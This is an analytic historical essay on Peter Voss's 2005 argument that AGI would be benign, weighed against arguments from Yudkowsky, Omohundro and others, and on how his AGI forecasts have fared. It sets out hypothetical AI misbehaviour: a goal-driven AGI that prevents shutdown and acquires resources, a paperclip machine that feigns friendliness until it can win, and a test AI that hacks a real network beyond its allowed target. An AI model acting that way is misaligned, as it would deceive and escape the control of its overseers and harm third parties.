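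This argument is good as long as the precaution causes little delay. Adding a safety feature to a design in progress might take a few months, but waiting for a proof before starting could take decades, and less careful groups may finish first. In 2001, Yudkowsky himself objected to slowing down for that reason. Voss, an egoist, also stood to lose personally from delay.

Even so, Voss was poorly placed to put safety off. He planned for a2i2's system to improve itself, which is what might make a takeoff fast. He also said at the Summit that AI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five, which would leave little time to work on safety later.

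### The sceptic on the staff

Goertzel shared these doubts but still joined the institute. In February 2002 he was recruiting for Novamente, an AI project he believed could start a hard takeoff once complete. About 20% of it was built, and he was not waiting for a theory of Friendliness before building the rest. By August 2007 Emerson was listing him as the institute's director of research.

This puzzled some of the institute's supporters. In *Advice for AI makers*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter had "always" found the appointment strange. The commenter pointed out that Goertzel was helping a friend build an AI in China, and asked how the institute could persuade anyone else to give up building one.

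Goertzel remained unconvinced by the institute's view. He later reconstructed the case for what he called its "Scary Idea" in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. According to this argument, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and will then probably end up as one of the vast majority of possible minds that do not fit human values well enough to keep people happy, or even alive. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

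The institute gave its top research job to Goertzel, so it is unlikely to have rejected Voss as an adviser over his opinions. Voss may never have asked, and he had a company to run.

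## Voss's 2005 case for benign AGI and how it has fared

In a lecture on 10 December 2005, Voss explained why he expected AGI to be good for people. He was speaking at the first colloquium on the law of transhuman persons held by the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist group. The group's journal published the lecture a few months later as *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (Voss, 2006). Voss warned that he was making several controversial statements he had no room to support, and gave references instead, including his essay on rational ethics, *True Morality*.

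Voss thought the pieces of AGI already existed and nobody had to invent any fundamental technology. He was convinced AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and a2i2 projected "three to six years". He expected the system to first become "ready to learn", a term from developmental psychology, meaning it would know enough to keep learning from books by itself. It would then become a good programmer and, because it would have the blueprints to its own design, start to improve itself. Some people expected the step from there to superintelligence to take 24 hours, others up to fifty years. Voss expected a "firm" takeoff lasting months, since new hardware and redesigned systems take time.

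Voss didn't think any government could stop AGI development. He thought too many people already knew too much about intelligence, and that courts and legislatures would be too slow. He told a meeting about law that legal mechanisms would be "largely ineffective", and joked that he might lose his green card for doubting that the legal system could keep up.

If a machine can go from child to superhuman in months and nobody can call it back, its goals matter a great deal. Voss argued that an AGI would have no agenda of its own unless its designers gave it one, that it would lack the survival instincts that evolution gave animals, and that it would be honest because it was rational. He concluded that there was little evidence that AGI by itself would harm people unless somebody specifically designed it to.

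### Agendas and instincts

Voss argued that people want machines to create value for them and have little reason to build machines with plans of their own. He believed that the desires for life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness come from evolution, so an AGI was very unlikely to have them. For that reason he saw little need for laws to protect AGIs. He added that if AGIs did want life and power, they would be "quite capable of looking after themselves", though such AGIs could also be a danger to people.

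Voss had a point about evolution. Animals that did not avoid death left fewer descendants, and no such process has shaped a program that somebody wrote. But a machine could resist being switched off for other reasons. Suppose researchers ask an AGI to find a cure for cancer. It will work faster with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It will never find the cure if somebody turns it off first, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Both reasons come from the task rather than from a built-in love of power or fear of death, and almost any other task would supply them. Omohundro made this argument at the 2007 Summit. Yudkowsky included it in a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan answered one by one in 2016. Yudkowsky's example was a machine that only wants to make paperclips and could use the atoms in people's bodies, even though it does not hate them.

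This argument applies best to a machine that plans far ahead and tries to get as much of something as it can. It hardly applies to a translation program, which does a limited job, stops, and would gain nothing from a second data centre. Voss would have had a good defence if he had proposed a limited tool like that, but he wanted a system that directs its own learning, rewrites itself and takes on open-ended problems.

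"Unless it is specifically designed to be" also assumes that designers get what they intend. A commenter on Caplan's post, who had repaired software that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware, pointed out that every large program ever written has had bugs. The commenter added that the repairs always began with some form of turning the thing off and restoring a backup, and that there is no backup of the universe to restore.

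Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not automatically nice and that a machine with an unrelated goal would still seek resources. He wasn't alarmed, because he found dangerous AIs plausible only to the extent that governments would build them on purpose. Voss thought much the same, and expected an AGI built by the military to be worse than one built by a2i2. But Caplan also doubted that AIs would gain capability very quickly. Slower progress would give people time to notice and fix a mistake, but Voss could not count on having that time because he expected a takeoff of months.

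A machine with no agenda of its own, as Voss expected, could still do harm that nobody intended. Suppose a company tests how well an AI can break into computers. The testers tell it that the target is a simulation, but somebody has connected the test to the internet by mistake. The AI finds signs that the target is real, disregards them because its task is to get in, and breaks into a stranger's network.

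### Honest because rational

Some years before the lecture, Voss had spent much time on whether a moral system could be based on rationality. He came to believe that many virtues, such as honesty and integrity, "are just a by-product of rationality". The idea suits the egoism he shared with Rand, because a sensible egoist notices that liars need more lies to cover the first ones and lose people's trust. Voss expected an AGI to think through the consequences better than a person does and to lack the primitive instincts that often get in the way of moral behaviour.

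The usual objection is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve any goal. Yudkowsky put it first in his 2016 list. An agent can use reasoning to work out how to get what it wants and to find conflicts between its wants, but it has to start from some want. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, call the belief that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral "an unspoken assumption", though Voss stated it explicitly.

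Honesty is a good test of the objection. People benefit from being honest when others can catch them lying and will have to deal with them again. That benefit shrinks as one party grows stronger, for the same reason that Hanson's courts and armies would not deter a superhuman AI. By the same calculation that keeps people honest, a rational machine that nobody can catch might do better by lying for as long as it needs people's trust. In Yudkowsky's version, the paperclip machine persuades its programmers that it is friendly and shows no sign of conflict until it is almost certain to win.

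Voss's own premises make this harder to answer. Honesty is good policy for somebody who wants to live well, but his AGI has no desire to live. If it has no interests for honesty to serve, it will tell the truth only if its makers or users want it to. Even a machine with a perfectly accurate picture of the world can mislead people. This weakens a reply Voss might have made, that honesty begins with not fooling oneself, though the reply is plausible because a reasoner that accepts convenient falsehoods will reason badly.

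### The obedient machine

Contrary to the usual fear of independent machines, Voss said that an AGI with a mind of its own may well be benign, rational and moral. He found an AGI that is purely a tool "much more frightening", because it is only as moral as the person using it. He had already made this claim in 2001, after EXTRO-5.

Suppose that an independent AGI turns out benign with probability p, and that the people who control an obedient AGI behave well with probability q. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the obedient AGI is more dangerous when p is larger than q.

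Voss gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Someone with his opinions might put p at 0.95 and q at 0.7. The independent machine then has a 5% chance of going wrong and the obedient one a 30% chance, six times as high. A critic who accepts the arguments about goals might agree that q is 0.7 but put p at 0.1. The independent machine then has a 90% chance of going wrong, three times that of the obedient one. The two people agree about q, which concerns human beings, and disagree only about p. Voss's supporting evidence, which was terrorists with engineered diseases and the growing power of small groups to do damage, all concerns q.

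Voss could have argued more strongly from q, though. He expected people to have personal AGIs, and one bad owner might be enough for a catastrophe. If 100 people control one AGI each, and each independently has a 99% chance of behaving well, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A critic who put p at 0.5 would then have to side with Voss, unless the 99 decent owners could stop the other one. His low opinion of the law also makes q worse, because it removes one restraint on bad owners.

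However, the two failures may not be equally bad. A tyrant generally wants living subjects, whereas a machine indifferent to people might leave none. With the numbers invented for Voss's argument, his claim fails if the independent machine's failure is more than six times as bad as the tyrant's.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the lecture. Voss said that an AGI would have essentially no agenda unless somebody designed one in, and that there was little reason to do so. It would therefore be a tool in human hands by default, which is the case he feared more. He did say that an AGI would have a mind of its own "in some very important sense", so perhaps he imagined a machine that forms its own judgements without having its own desires. But judgement alone won't make a machine refuse a murderous order. It would have to care about something more than obeying, which would give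 it at least a small agenda.

Voss answered that AGI would improve the people who used it. He pictured a personal "oracle" that would know its owner's deepest secrets and help the owner think decisions through. If the owner was about to lose their temper, it would whisper in their ear, asking whether that was really smart. He also expected AGI to make people richer, and thought that richer societies tend to become more benevolent. Voss admitted that he had not explored the subject "to a great degree", but he had a strong sense that AGI would make people more rational and more moral.

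Such an adviser would help well-meaning people who keep making mistakes, but it would also help a careful swindler become more careful. Voss partly recognized this when he asked whether AGIs might be "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse. He thought that even people who start wars ultimately want others to be happy and live good lives, but choose badly because they think short-term. That is no doubt true of some, but others start wars for land or power and get what they wanted.

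He also expected people to rely on the oracle until they could no longer tell its decisions from their own. The owner would then hardly control it, and the outcome would depend on the machine's values after all. If takeoff lasts only months, people would also have very little time to improve their character.

Voss was still promoting the idea in a 2026 video interview, FindTube's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, where he described a personal assistant that its user owns, like "a little angel on your shoulder". He complained that the AI systems people actually use do the opposite, because companies optimise them to hold users' attention and agree with them. He blamed both the technology and the companies' philosophy. But if he is right about today's assistants, the moral benefit doesn't come automatically with clever advice, and someone has to design for it.

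### Three to six years

Voss's forecast of three to six years, counted from the lecture, pointed to AGI between December 2008 and December 2011. Neither a2i2 nor anyone else had built it by then, or by December 2015, when his more cautious estimate of ten years ended. In 2008 he launched Smart Action, which used a2i2's engine to answer telephone calls for businesses. He told Faggella that people hate getting a computer on the line and that his product would make them "hate it less".

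Some people doubted Voss's forecasts well before they failed. In a 2007 online argument about transhumanism, one participant complained that Voss and Goertzel often made extreme claims about how close world-changing technologies were, and had been poorly calibrated for years. The complaint came from someone who took superintelligence seriously and thought that reducing risks to humanity's existence mattered a great deal.

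Voss was also far more optimistic about timing than other AGI enthusiasts. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), researchers asked 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference when an AI would pass a Turing test, that is, pass for human in conversation. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Yudkowsky would not name a year. In a comment on Caplan's post, he wrote that nobody had good knowledge of the date, though he seemed to be planning for AGI in 8 to 40 years.

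Voss mainly blames the delay on a lack of money. He said in 2026 that AGI could have been built twenty years earlier, but that it would have taken a lot of money, which was very hard to raise. It certainly was, but he made the 2005 forecast while running a small company that had been short of cash since its first year, so he should have allowed for that. The people at the 2009 conference moved their forecasts by only a few years when the researchers asked them to imagine $100 billion in funding.

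By April 2014 Voss had changed his mind about the timing. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, listed Voss's "[revised] optimism" and his timeline for AGI among the subjects of an hour-long interview. The interview's subtitle, *Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!*, suggests that his view of the benefits had not changed. In a second interview a month later, *Peter Voss [Part 2]* (Danaylov, 2014), he discussed whether and how higher intelligence can make people moral.

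Voss's companies have twice moved from AGI research to commercial products. He ran Smart Action until 2013, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, but its investors did not share his interest in human-level AI. He started AGI Innovations to continue the research, and Aigo followed in 2017. One of Aigo's best-known customers was the group that owns 1-800-Flowers, which normally hired 3,000 temporary staff for Valentine's Day. Voss says that Aigo's system automated 90% of the customer chats. To achieve this, his team had to enter business rules and other knowledge by hand, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. He had founded a2i2 to build a machine that would not need this manual work.

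About 18 months before the 2026 interview, Voss put the commercial business on hold and had the hand-built knowledge removed. Half his staff are now what he calls "AI psychologists", who write a curriculum and teach the system as they would a small child. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave in Austin that February, calls the engine a "proto-AGI" on its way to human level. Voss thinks it can reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he finds the money. His estimate of the time remaining has at least halved since 2005, while the expected date has moved from around 2010 to around 2027.

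### "Not smart enough"

His view of the danger has changed less than his timetable. In the 2026 interview he called the idea that AI will kill everyone "nonsense" and accused a well-funded "cottage industry" of spreading fear. He said he had written extensively about the risks and was not simply dismissive. His main reason, as in 2005, was that humans have a "selfish gene" that drives them to survive and reproduce, and an AI will not have one.

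Voss did make one important addition when the interviewers asked about chatbots that had encouraged violence or suicide. He answered that such systems have no understanding of human values that they apply consistently, and that an AGI would have to have human flourishing as the value system "that is trained into it". In 2005 he had said that AGI would be safe unless somebody designed it to do harm. His newer position, that somebody has to design it to do good, is much closer to what he wrote in 1996 and to Yudkowsky's view.

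Even so, Voss does not regard alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right values, as a serious obstacle. He called it a by-product of technology that is badly designed and "not smart enough". Yudkowsky had answered a similar argument in a June 2006 message to Hibbard, who had proposed training a machine to recognise happiness in faces and voices and making whatever it recognised as happiness its goal. Yudkowsky asked what would stop it from filling the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would never make such a stupid mistake. Yudkowsky argued that it would be a mistake only by the programmers' standard, because the machine does not review its code and reject a wrong goal: "The AI *is* the code." A smarter machine would better understand what its makers had meant, but would still pursue the goal they had actually given it.

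Intelligence prevents some accidents. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal user because it misunderstands them would respond better if it were more intelligent. But Voss himself says that companies optimise chatbots to hold people's attention. A more intelligent chatbot with that goal would be better at holding it.

Most of Voss's public comments these days are about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2025 he told Keen, in *Episode 2534*, that they are a "dead end". His main objection is that they can't learn as they go, because a company trains the model once, at great expense, and its contents are then fixed. A child, by contrast, can recognise a giraffe after seeing one picture. *LLMs are not the Path to AGI* adds a calculation about reliability. If a model gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, it will complete eight steps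 without an error only 66% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the model never goes back to fix a mistake.

His alternative is still recognisably his 2002 plan. Aigo's system keeps all its knowledge in one network, which can change with every new input, and it runs on a single ordinary computer. This approach has not produced the machines that people now call AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined the term. Astra might not qualify under Voss's definition, which requires a system to learn incrementally and in real time.

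Still, Astra does well at something close to what Voss said language models could not do. The ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. Voss was right that memory matters a great deal, but OpenAI's model benefited from it without using his architecture.
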